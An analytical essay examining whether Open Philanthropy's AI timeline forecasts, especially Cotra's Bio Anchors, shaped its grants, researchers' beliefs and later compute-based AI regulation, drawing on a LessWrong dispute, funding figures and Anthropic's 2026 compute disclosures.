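Karnofsky's later defence depends less on the forecasts. In the thread he denied that bad predictions imply bad decisions. A trader needs to know whether to buy or sell a share and how to hedge the risk, but does not need a careful probability for every future price. Similarly, Karnofsky had tried to spend no more effort on predicting dates than his decisions required. A 10% to 50% chance by 2036 was already enough for him to treat the matter as urgent. Between 2016 and 2022 he spent considerable time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years, and whether it was already doing those things.

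Karnofsky also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions. Many of them wanted more aggressive funding of technical research on controlling AI and less effort on policy. Some wanted Open Philanthropy to maximise the amount of money it gave away. Karnofsky said he would not wish for more of that attitude even if he knew human-level AI was a year away.

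Karnofsky is judging his own record here, and the argument covers only grants. The man on the steamship might have been quietly paying for lifeboats while his speech kept passengers in their seats. Yudkowsky said that even if the man also urged people to prepare for an early sinking, whether that excused him would depend on what would have happened without him. As far as Yudkowsky could see, only ChatGPT changed many minds, and after that Open Philanthropy's public views held people back. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answered that the analogy failed because the man in the suit was also one of the main people preparing for an early sinking. (He and others argue that most of the grants were meant for worlds in which AI comes early, where they thought money would achieve more.)

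Nobody can observe what would have happened without Cotra's estimates, but there is some evidence about which ones people might have used instead. In 2020 she expected a training run costing $1 billion by 2025. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Yudkowsky suspected that such forecasters had sensed what kind of disagreement their funder wanted to hear. The participant who cited the figures answered that forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have predicted faster progress, because its staff did. That seems the better explanation, and it supports Karnofsky's view. If Open Philanthropy had published nothing, many readers would probably have turned to respected forecasters who were further from the truth than Cotra was. But Yudkowsky would have preferred no number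 at all, and the comparison does not show that this would have been worse.

### Kokotajlo: everyone should start from the same model

In an earlier comment quoted in the LessWrong thread, Kokotajlo called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines. He compared it to the models that climate scientists use, and thought other ways of forecasting AI were more like extrapolating from past temperatures or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials. He therefore considered it a mistake to average a date from Cotra's model with one from long-run economic growth. He thought everyone should start from a version of her model and change whatever they disagreed with.

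Averaging forecasts can hide the assumptions behind them, as a table of methods that Karnofsky compiled in 2021 shows. Bio Anchors gave about an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Another Open Philanthropy report gave 20%, based only on how long people had been trying to build such AI, how much effort they had put in and their lack of success so far. The average is 50%, but someone who thinks 50% is too high has no particular assumption to dispute. Karnofsky took the second report as a reason not to be too surprised if transformative AI came soon. He did not average the two figures, and his own estimate of two in three was closer to that of Bio Anchors.

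Kokotajlo also thought the model assumed very little. Someone who believes that training data will run short before computation does can still use it. They would enter a much larger compute requirement and replace Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress with the trend they expect in data collection. When Kokotajlo replaced each input in her spreadsheet with his own estimate, he got a median of about 2030.

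This way of working lets people argue about one input at a time. Kokotajlo had written an essay about what developers could do with twelve orders of magnitude more computation than they had in 2020. In *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, a reviewer assumed that the essay's argument for short timelines depended on someone getting that much computation soon. Kokotajlo replied that it did not, and that he did not even believe this would happen. The essay was about how much computation would be required, which is a separate question from when anyone could afford it.

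People who use the same model can still disagree. In a 2023 written dialogue, also called *AI Timelines*, Cotra and Kokotajlo both relied on a model of this type but spent half the conversation on their differences with each other. The other half covered their differences with the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median estimate for when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times more energy was 2177.

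A critic in the LessWrong thread objected that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, people start with an intuition and then look for inputs that match it. Kokotajlo conceded that people often fit models to their intuitions, and that intuition was central to his own work. But as he remembered it, playing with the model had changed his intuitions and helped him state and refine them. Another participant doubted that Kokotajlo had really built on Cotra's work. That doubt has some merit, because he disagreed with her most about the compute requirement, which is what her report uses biology to estimate.

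The claim that the model assumes almost nothing is harder to defend. Almost any opinion about AI can be turned into a compute requirement that falls over time, but someone who expects advanced AI to depend on an unpredictable discovery would have to enter an enormous requirement that suddenly drops one day. The forecast would then be a guess, made outside the model, about when that day comes.

A field that followed Kokotajlo's advice would also have fewer outside checks. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra recalled that her overall view in 2020 had been close to the model's output because other ways of looking at the question "didn't do much to push back". Her experience illustrates the risk of having only one model. Other methods existed, as Karnofsky's table shows, but even the person who knew the model best found little reason in them to depart from its output.

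Alexander (2026) gives some support to Kokotajlo in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concluding that most of the framework had held up and that one bad input, the rate of algorithmic progress, had caused most of the error. People working within a shared model can find and fix an error in a named input. Yudkowsky's objection to this use of the model is also milder than his main charge. He said he would probably not have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled the estimate "Obviously wrong but maybe somebody builds on it someday". Cotra had attached strong caveats, so this part of the dispute is about how Open Philanthropy and its readers treated the estimate afterwards.

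### How far a weak argument should move anyone

The most careful exchange in the LessWrong thread was about whether it is a mistake to change one's beliefs a lot, or to invest a lot, because of an argument that is rather crazy by absolute standards but is the best one available.

The participant who prompted the question had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy funded. He had called Cotra's approach the worst form of timeline prediction except for all the others. He now said that it would usually be a mistake to adopt the model's distribution unchanged, to stop looking for other arguments, or to do things that would be very harmful if the model were moderately wrong. But he thought someone who had started with only vague opinions could still reasonably change their beliefs a lot. He also thought that, because doing nothing is a choice too, making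 a consequential decision could be reasonable.

His questioner replied with an argument from probability. For someone choosing between early and late arrival, the rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of meeting such an argument if AI comes early ÷ chance of meeting it if AI comes late).

A really good argument that AI will arrive early is much more likely to exist if that is true. If it is five times more likely, finding one should raise a belief of 50% to 83%. But people can produce crazy arguments for any date, whatever the truth. If a crazy argument is only 1.1 times more likely to exist when its conclusion is true, it should raise a belief of 50% to just 52%.

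The questioner's version of the point was that nobody has thought of most of the relevant hypotheses about how AI will develop, so people begin with weak guesses and analogies. A new model works out one hypothesis in detail, but the detail does not make that hypothesis likely. Suppose someone gave transformative AI a 20% chance by 2050 before reading Cotra, whose model gives 46%. If they think there is a 10% chance that her framework is broadly right, and otherwise keep their old view, they should move to 0.1 × 46% + 0.9 × 20%, or about 23%. If they give the framework a 50% chance, they should move to 33%.

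The first participant accepted this reasoning but disagreed that Bio Anchors was unlikely. He gave it a "medium" probability of being a generally good framework. He had used "best available" to mean the most informative of all the arguments on the question, including those from intuition. He agreed that it would usually be a mistake to change one's beliefs greatly because of an argument that was merely the clearest or most detailed.

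He also worried about the model's assumption that the gap between natural and man-made things is roughly the same across domains at a given time, which allows a comparison of eyes with cameras to inform a comparison of brains with neural networks. The main support for this assumption was an eight-page document. He would have trusted it more if someone had specified exactly which measures to compare, added more examples, and checked whether the gap was also similar across domains in 1950 or 2000. That would have been a lot of work for the few people able to do it, and he thought Davidson's takeoff model was a better use of their time.

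By the end, the two disagreed mainly about how much weight the framework deserved. Readers who met Bio Anchors in 2020 had to make the same judgement, which was harder because it was the only detailed model. It was both the clearest argument and the one everyone discussed, so it was easy to mistake clarity for evidence. In 2026, Alexander advised treating such forecasts as small updates that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty. This sensibly limits how much one model can change a person's beliefs, but a small increase in the chance of something very serious can still justify spending a lot of money. Karnofsky could therefore accept everything the questioner said and still defend his grants.

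### The facts in dispute

Much of the argument depends on facts that people could in principle check, such as whether Open Philanthropy would have made different grants if its staff had expected AI by 2035 and thought catastrophe as likely as not. Yudkowsky's charge is right only if the grants would have been different. Karnofsky's account of planning for three, five and ten years implies that they would have been much the same, or worse. Grant records and the reasons people wrote down at the time are better evidence here than anyone's memory in 2025.

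The views also differ on whether researchers took their dates and topics from the models. Ord's figures are three years older than Bio Anchors, so his colleagues cannot have got their medians from it. The former researcher from Berkeley said that someone at Open Philanthropy had once refused to tell him their opinion on a question because they didn't want grantees to adjust their views to match. He still thought people deferred to the organisation a lot, more because its staff had a reputation as good thinkers than because of its money. Yudkowsky expects that researchers knew what their funder wanted without being told.

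Finally, they disagree about whether a rival model would have helped. Kokotajlo's position implies that people could have corrected the dates by arguing about the inputs to Cotra's model, as he did. But if the fault lay in the model's structure, or if everyone using it neglected the same input, the field needed someone who had not started from that model.

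## Did the estimates decide where the money went?

Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority four years before it had a model of when advanced AI would arrive. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called this estimate moderately robust, and he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. Without this view, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but a lower priority. So an estimate did help decide how much effort the organisation put into the field, but it predated both Cotra's and Carlsmith's models.

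### Ten per cent within twenty years

The estimate came mainly from conversations. Karnofsky had looked at expert surveys and hardware trends and found them little help. He relied more on three technical advisors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were junior researchers and close friends of his. They and three other early-career researchers were listing the kinds of reasoning that people can do and that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. The list did not look especially long. Many of the problems on it might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky combined the subjective views of the people working on the list and arrived at a chance of 10% or more.

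He said he could have settled on a much lower figure if the list had been longer and more varied, or if the advisors had given different odds. But the list was unpublished and the conversations were undocumented, so he did not expect to convince outsiders, and anyone who doubted the 10% had no calculation to correct.

In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. His team had asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside its circle and had spoken to 25. Most seemed broadly supportive, though few had thought much about the risks, and a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk. He also explained that a 20-year window counted as urgent for a philanthropist because many past grants had taken a very long time to produce results. That year's commitment to AI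 was larger in senior staff time than in money, since few organisations were ready to receive a large grant.

In 2021, after Bio Anchors, Karnofsky's figure for 2036 was still more than 10%. A straight line between Cotra's probabilities for 2030 and 2050 gives roughly 19% for 2036, so her model supported a belief he already held and had acted on. A much lower result, such as 1%, would have been a better test of the model's influence, because Karnofsky would have had to choose between the calculation and his friends' judgement.

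The dates show that the models were not the reason Open Philanthropy entered the field, but the models could still have affected its later grants or how much it was willing to spend.

### What Open Philanthropy spent

According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, last updated in January 2025, Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or about 12% of all its giving. In 2023 it gave about $46 million. From 2017 to 2022 it gave an average of about $48 million a year if the $336 million excludes 2024, or about $38 million a year if it includes 2024.

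Either way, 2023 was an ordinary year. A large and lasting increase after Bio Anchors in 2020, or a quick response to ChatGPT in late 2022, should have put 2023 well above the earlier average. But a single year is weak evidence, because a few big grants can dominate the total. Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.67 million, while the median was $257,000. A six-year average could also hide a rise or fall that lasted a year or two.

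Funding grew faster in later years. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures cover security and the training of new people as well as technical research. The overview uses a narrower definition and counts only $63.6 million for 2024, so the apparent rise from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 is mostly due to the difference in definitions.

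Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform that makes grants itself, gives a third count. The count includes $85 million for 2025 from a broader fund for catastrophic risks. The table shows Open Philanthropy's share of the listed total from all funders.

| Period | Amount | Who counted | Share of listed funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022, yearly average | $38–48 million | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* | – |
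| 2023 | $46 million | same | – |
| 2024 | $63.6 million | same | 57% |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving | – |
| 2025 | $351 million | same | – |
| 2025 | $409 million | Manifund | about 72% |
| 2026, expected | about $1 billion | same | about 54% |

The share has stayed above half since 2024, with no clear trend. The 2026 figure is lower mostly because of two other funders. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million and Longview Philanthropy to give $200 million. All the percentages are rough, since Manifund counts some money twice when it passes from one funder to another, and neither total includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The overview puts that spending at about $32 million a year for four companies.

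Before 2024, applicants had another very large funder for only one short period. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, and its parent company went bankrupt that November.

The percentages probably understate how much the field depends on one source of money. About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, is also contributing $29 million of the $63 million in the latest main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, long the second-largest funder. But he does not pick those grants, and the people who advise on them now include some of Open Philanthropy's critics. Yudkowsky is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, some of it from Moskovitz.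 These arrangements have changed who has a say, but they came years after the period Yudkowsky asked about.

### Why a funder might bet on early arrival

In the LessWrong comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Shlegeris argued that Open Philanthropy's median mattered much less than Yudkowsky supposed. He said many of its staff thought they could do more good if AI came early and was dangerous, and chose grants with that case in mind. He had the impression that most of the money for AI safety went to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years and risks higher than 10%. He thought someone who planned only for AI that was more than 30 years away and fairly safe would have run a very different programme.

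The argument is that if transformative AI comes soon, few people will have worked on its safety by then, so each extra researcher will matter more. Their research is also more likely to apply to the systems that need it. Karnofsky had once thought technical safety work was premature because transformative AI would be built so differently from existing systems. By 2016 he gave that objection much less weight for AI that might arrive within 20 years.

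Leverage can outweigh a late median estimate, as an example with invented numbers shows. A funder can pay for either experiments on today's systems or a long programme to train new researchers. It thinks there is a 20% chance that AI comes early, and it scores how much good each grant would do.

| Grant (invented scores) | If AI comes early | If AI comes late | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on today's systems | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4 |
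| Training programme | 0 | 1.5 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 |

The experiments have twice the expected value of the training programme, even though the funder thinks AI will probably come late. They stay ahead as long as the chance of early arrival is above about 9%. At 5%, the training programme is the better choice. A funder who estimates 10% should therefore make the same choice as one who estimates 50%, which fits Karnofsky's claim that anything from 10% to 50% by 2036 was enough for him to act urgently.

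The conclusion depends heavily on the 10 in the first column. Early arrival also leaves less time for a grant to achieve anything, so someone who expects most safety research to take 15 years to become useful might enter 1 instead. The experiments would then score 0.6, and the funder should choose the training programme. Much of what Open Philanthropy planned in 2016 was slow work of this kind, such as building up institutions and getting more technically trained people to think about the risks. Karnofsky said he preferred projects that would be useful in many scenarios to ones that depended on a precise prediction. That preference makes a funder less dependent on its timeline, but it is a different policy from betting on early arrival.

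Shlegeris supported his claim about timelines with Karnofsky's 2016 statement. He believed that Open Philanthropy treated the risk of catastrophe in the same way, but acknowledged that he had not given evidence for this. In 2016, Karnofsky's rough impression was that a globally catastrophic AI accident was not very likely overall, given the precautions he expected people to take, but he wanted to fund work on such accidents because the stakes were so high. That is consistent with Shlegeris's account, but it does not show how the money would have been divided if Karnofsky had thought a catastrophe as likely as not.

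### How fast to spend

Leverage can settle which grants a funder prefers without settling how much it should spend this year. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder has $100 million for safety experiments over two decades, and that transformative AI has a probability p of arriving at the end of the first. Money spent in the first decade helps whenever AI arrives, while money saved for the second is wasted if AI is already here. Each extra dollar in a decade does less good than the one before, so let the good done grow with the square root of that decade's spending. The best division is then

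first-decade spending ÷ second-decade spending = 1 ÷ (1 − p)².

The funder should spend about $55 million in the first decade if p is 10%, and $80 million, almost half as much again, if p is 50%. In the earlier example the funder would choose experiments at either value of p, but the difference matters a great deal for how fast it should spend.

Events in 2025 and 2026 suggest that real funders are sensitive to this too. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety are on course to grow about sixfold in two years. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote that transformative AI may arrive soon, and Coefficient Giving describes the expansion as a response to that possibility. Its staff had already made the argument from leverage in 2016, so leverage alone can hardly explain why spending rose so steeply a decade later.

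Part of the growth has other explanations. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the organisation's total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, and the amount it directed from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna more than doubled, to over $200 million. AI safety spending still grew about twice as fast as the total. Biosecurity spending grew just as quickly as AI safety spending, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026. The two increases are only partly separate, because Oehlsen gave the same reason for both. By 2025 the organisation's staff had also watched AI improve for several years, so it is hard to attribute the change to any one forecast.

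Spending may have been low between 2020 and 2022 because there were too few good projects to fund, rather than because the median estimate was 2050. Karnofsky had complained of a shortage of projects in 2016, and the former Berkeley researcher recalled few in 2020 that were ready to spend money on changing public views of AI. Lack of money was probably not the limit, since AI safety received only about an eighth of Open Philanthropy's grants.

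However, a funder in a hurry can help create projects when there are too few. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which invites people to found new AI safety organisations and offers them from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Open Philanthropy might have tried something similar in 2020 if it had expected AI within ten years. It might also have wasted a lot of money, as Karnofsky feared when he resisted calls to make grants faster. A funder that thinks more money is needed also may not provide all of it. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, a post from October 2025, the organisation said total funding was still too low and asked other donors to support areas that its main backers were not well placed to fund.

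### The grants to MIRI

MIRI is the best-documented case, because Open Philanthropy published unusually full reasons for its first grant there. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant so far. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, all from a mathematical research programme called Agent Foundations. Four technical advisors and eight outside academics took part in the reviews, and a programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. The reviewers found most of it technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisors compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be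 unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress.

Timelines did affect the decision, but the prospect of AI arriving early counted against MIRI, the opposite of what Yudkowsky's charge would suggest. The advisors strongly agreed that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the approach behind today's AI, produced transformative AI within 20 years. A funder confident of having 50 years might have valued slow mathematical work more.

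Open Philanthropy gave MIRI money in 2016 partly because the two disagreed about risk, though it gave only a third of the yearly amount under discussion. It noted that MIRI assigned an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents, and thought it useful for some researchers to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail. It also wanted to reward MIRI for raising the problem early, and was unsure of its own technical assessment.

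Three of the four advisors, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, had also supplied much of the basis for the 10% estimate. The fourth was Paul Christiano. A small group of trusted friends therefore influenced both the estimate of when AI might arrive and the judgement of which research would be useful if it did. No quantitative model was involved, and outsiders had even less chance to examine the reasoning than they later had with Bio Anchors.

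Open Philanthropy increased its support the following year. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of one of MIRI's results by a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had also worried in 2016 that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, and it worried less once it had made several other grants in the field. It did not cite a change in timelines as a reason. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records that it recommended another $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019.

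In its 2016 write-up, Open Philanthropy gave its doubts about the research as the primary reason for choosing the smaller sum. One participant in the LessWrong thread remembered the write-up as saying that the choice was made for the sake of appearances, which is partly right, since Open Philanthropy later said that appearances were a factor.

These three grants show that estimates of quality and reputation could matter more than a date. All three came before the Cotra and Carlsmith reports, so they cannot be used to test what Yudkowsky says staff told him about those reports.

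### What applicants heard

Yudkowsky did not say when staff told him that MIRI should address the premises of those two reports, but it is very unlikely to have been before 2020. The former Berkeley researcher, by contrast, met the staff member who withheld an opinion from him to avoid swaying grantees. The researcher found this frustrating and protested that he and his colleagues had strong views of their own.

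Both memories may be accurate. Open Philanthropy had many staff, and one might have offered advice on how to apply while another kept quiet on principle. The researcher agreed with Yudkowsky about what the organisation believed. If he had to attribute a view to Open Philanthropy around 2020, he would choose a median of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. But he didn't think these beliefs had much effect on its grants for technical research, for the reason Shlegeris gave.

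The people choosing grants may also have held different views from the published ones. Shlegeris thought at the time that Carlsmith's low estimate was silly, and believed that most of those working on AI grants at Open Philanthropy put the risk of a takeover higher. In the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, MacAskill recalled that in 2017 close advisors to Open Philanthropy's staff had timelines of 10 to 20 years. If so, an applicant who addressed Cotra's median and Carlsmith's 5% might have been answering arguments that the grantmaker did not accept.

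All this testimony dates from 2025, and everyone who gave it had some stake in the answer. Yudkowsky's institute had depended on Open Philanthropy for much of its budget, and Shlegeris co-founded Redwood Research, another Open Philanthropy grantee. Written reasons for the grants and rejections of 2021 and 2022 would be better evidence, especially where an applicant had openly disputed the two reports. Without those records, Yudkowsky's recollection is good evidence that some staff presented the estimates as premises for funding, but not that the estimates changed particular decisions.

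Keeping quiet about a private opinion could achieve little once the reports were public, because any applicant could read them and guess which assumptions would make a proposal look sensible.

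## Did the models decide what researchers believed and studied?

Researchers could take their AI timelines from Cotra even when no grant was at stake. In October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Clarke asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whom they deferred to on timelines. The 91 respondents could each rank up to three choices. Clarke (2023) reported in *Deference on AI timelines* that Cotra and "myself" each came up at least twice as often as any other answer.

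### Whom people deferred to

Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. The pattern hardly changed when Clarke gave first choices three points, second choices two and third choices one.

Some of these people rely on the same arguments, so Clarke also grouped the answers into five clusters. These were Open Philanthropy (Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Bio Anchors itself), Yudkowsky and MIRI, Kokotajlo alone, people who relied on their own judgement, and everyone else. This grouping may understate the reach of Cotra's model, because Kokotajlo used it too, with his own inputs. Of the five people at the top of the list, only Yudkowsky had published a long attack on the model.

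Some respondents who answered "myself" may also have been using Cotra's model. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022), published when the survey launched, gives examples of how to describe one's sources honestly. In one, someone puts their own numbers into Bio Anchors after half an hour's thought and arrives at 2030, without knowing whether they accept all the model's assumptions. That person could truthfully claim an independent view, although Cotra chose every variable in it. Clarke acknowledged that respondents probably drew the line between deferring and thinking for themselves in different places.

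The survey has other weaknesses. Anyone who saw the announcement could answer, so the 91 respondents were probably not typical even of forum users. People who follow the timelines debate closely are also more likely to know Cotra's name. Clarke did not ask how much weight respondents gave to each choice. One commenter suspected that people like to say they have their own view, and suggested the results show whom people *claim* to defer to. Clarke thought deference to the most popular choices was probably higher than the counts implied, since some of the less popular people named may have deferred to them.

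The survey also didn't compare people's estimates from before and after they read Cotra, though a reader of Clarke's earlier post proposed studying deference that way. The survey is good evidence that Cotra was the main outside authority on timelines for this group in late 2022, but much weaker evidence that her report changed their estimates.

### Ten people and one source

Clarke worried most about double counting. He suspected that few of the people who quoted a timeline had worked one out themselves, and that everyone was treating everyone else's views as independent evidence when those views all came from perhaps ten people.

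Suppose someone starts with even odds that transformative AI will arrive before 2040, then hears ten acquaintances say that it will. Suppose also that one careful, independent judgement should double the odds. If the acquaintances made ten such judgements, the odds would be multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the person's belief would rise from 50% to 99.9%. But if they are all repeating the conclusion of the same report, there is only one judgement, and the belief should rise to 67%. Real cases usually fall somewhere between, and the more the sources overlap, the less each new one adds.

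These situations can be hard to tell apart by listening. In a comment on Clarke's post, Evan Gaensbauer recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When he asked why, they said smart people they trusted had told them. He spoke to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later, so deferring to Hassabis was sensible, but hearing it from a dozen people should have added little to hearing it from him.

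A detailed model can make this mistake harder to notice. Another commenter pointed out that people who hear technical reasons for a date may believe the reasons persuaded them when they are really trusting the speaker. Someone who can recite Cotra's six estimates might easily feel they have checked her forecast.

The obvious remedy is to listen to people outside the circle, but Clarke's respondents gave less weight than he expected to the forecasting site Metaculus and to the large surveys of AI researchers by Grace and her colleagues. Clarke approved, because many of the surveyed researchers gave inconsistent answers and forecasting is not their job. But most of those researchers had probably never read Bio Anchors, so their errors were likely to differ from the circle's. In the same discussion, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller warned about "anti-deference", the habit of dismissing outside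 sceptics, or whole disciplines such as cognitive science, because they disagree with the community.

However, double counting did not produce uniform opinions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 experts, found more opposition than the interviewer had expected to standard views, such as the view that takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat. The interviews were about scenarios and strategy and took place well after ChatGPT had given everyone new evidence, so they provide little evidence about the dates people were forecasting in 2022. They are still evidence against the idea that the whole field took its opinions from one source.

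### How forecasts travel

Researchers who study AI safety from outside have paid more attention to its institutions than to any one model. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk as a single "epistemic community", meaning that they share values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

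They open with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, and chooses a career because of what people there say about AI. The student ends up building language models at a technology company and reading safety papers from the forums in the evenings. Such a student could pick up a forecast from a careers adviser, a prize announcement or a forum thread without opening Cotra's report. The forecast would then have reached many more people than Clarke's respondents.

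The argument also explains how ideas leave the community, since its members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations. A small example is Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law. By the time it came out, two of its thirteen authors had moved to Coefficient Giving and one to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Such moves help explain how similar ideas appear in many places, but they also make a particular model's influence harder to isolate, because the same people bring many other ideas with them.

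Academic publishing might have provided more independent criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and lost some of academia's strengths as well as its flaws. But Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal issue in which Ahmed and colleagues published, argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science papers can say (recounted in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). Academic reviewers would still have been useful to a field that relies on one model, because their blind spots would have been different.

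### From forecasting with compute to regulating it

If Bio Anchors steered research, its influence might show in the large body of work on how fast training computation grows, who controls it, and whether governments should limit it.

The connection is clearest at Epoch AI, a research group founded in 2022 that collects data on how much computation goes into notable AI models. Anyone who wanted to improve Cotra's forecast needed this kind of data. Epoch's early work included explanations of Bio Anchors and new estimates of some of the forecast's inputs. Open Philanthropy was a major funder.

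The evidence linking Bio Anchors to the law is much weaker. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its developer extra duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the compute thresholds in later American bills to Biden's order, but no document seems to trace the order's threshold to Bio Anchors.

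| Rule or proposal | Training operations | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | 10²⁶ | – |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Regulators can also designate smaller models |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Extra duties for companies with high revenue |
| Anthropic's proposal (June 2026) | 10²⁵ | More than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |

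The thresholds do not resemble Cotra's estimates. The lowest of her six medians is 10²⁸, a hundred times the American threshold, and her medium-horizon estimate is hundreds of millions of times higher than that threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, between the two thresholds. Officials seem to have based the thresholds on the largest models of the day, rather than on any particular theory of how much computation transformative AI would need.

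Bio Anchors is also an odd source for a fixed compute threshold. Its compute requirement falls as algorithms improve, so its readers had reason to expect any fixed number of operations to go out of date. Legislators adopted the number of operations, which is easy to count, and left out the other part of effective compute, algorithmic efficiency, which is harder to measure.

Scaling laws are a more likely common cause. In January 2020, eight months before Cotra shared her draft, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, showed that language models get smoothly better at predicting text as training computation grows. In 2018, OpenAI had also published a widely read chart of how quickly that computation was increasing. These results gave Cotra a reason to base a forecast on computation, and would have given governments a reason to monitor it even without her forecast.

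Compute is also convenient for regulators. Before training begins, a company can calculate it from the number of chips and the hours they will run, whereas a test for dangerous abilities requires a working model and some agreement about what to test. Money is just as easy to count. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. But those thresholds identify rich companies, so a regulator who wants to identify powerful models still needs another measure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* later combined compute and financial thresholds.

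Bio Anchors probably made compute a more familiar unit among the people who advised governments, but the laws would most likely have used compute anyway.

### Claude models below the threshold

In December 2026 Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that test how well the unit works. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases considerably fewer. A colleague confirmed that the count included both the initial training on text and reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks. Kaplan said the recent growth in what models can do had come mainly from algorithmic progress, though he still thought compute might be the most important resource for AI research.

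Cotra's forecasting framework can account for this, because effective compute includes algorithmic gains. But a researcher who tracked only the number of operations was tracking the factor that contributed less.

The disclosure is a bigger problem for fixed thresholds. Most of the year's Claude models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, which begins at 10²⁶ operations. The gap will also tend to widen. If, for example, the computation needed for a given level of ability fell threefold each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. The three-year figure is below the European threshold as well.

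Kaplan also said that public estimates of how much computation Claude models used had typically been too high. This weakens the case that compute is easy to measure. A company can count its own operations, but outsiders have to guess them from prices, speeds and chip supplies. Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed estimates of this kind on LessWrong, had put one family of Claude models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After Kaplan's statement, he thought several of them had probably used fewer than 10²⁶.

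Nesov was replying to backslashN (2026), who in *backslashN's Shortform* called the news really bad for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish advances in algorithms, assuming that inspectors would be watching every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less computation than the planners assumed, a smaller and less conspicuous group of chips would be enough. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier and that a pause could not last as long.

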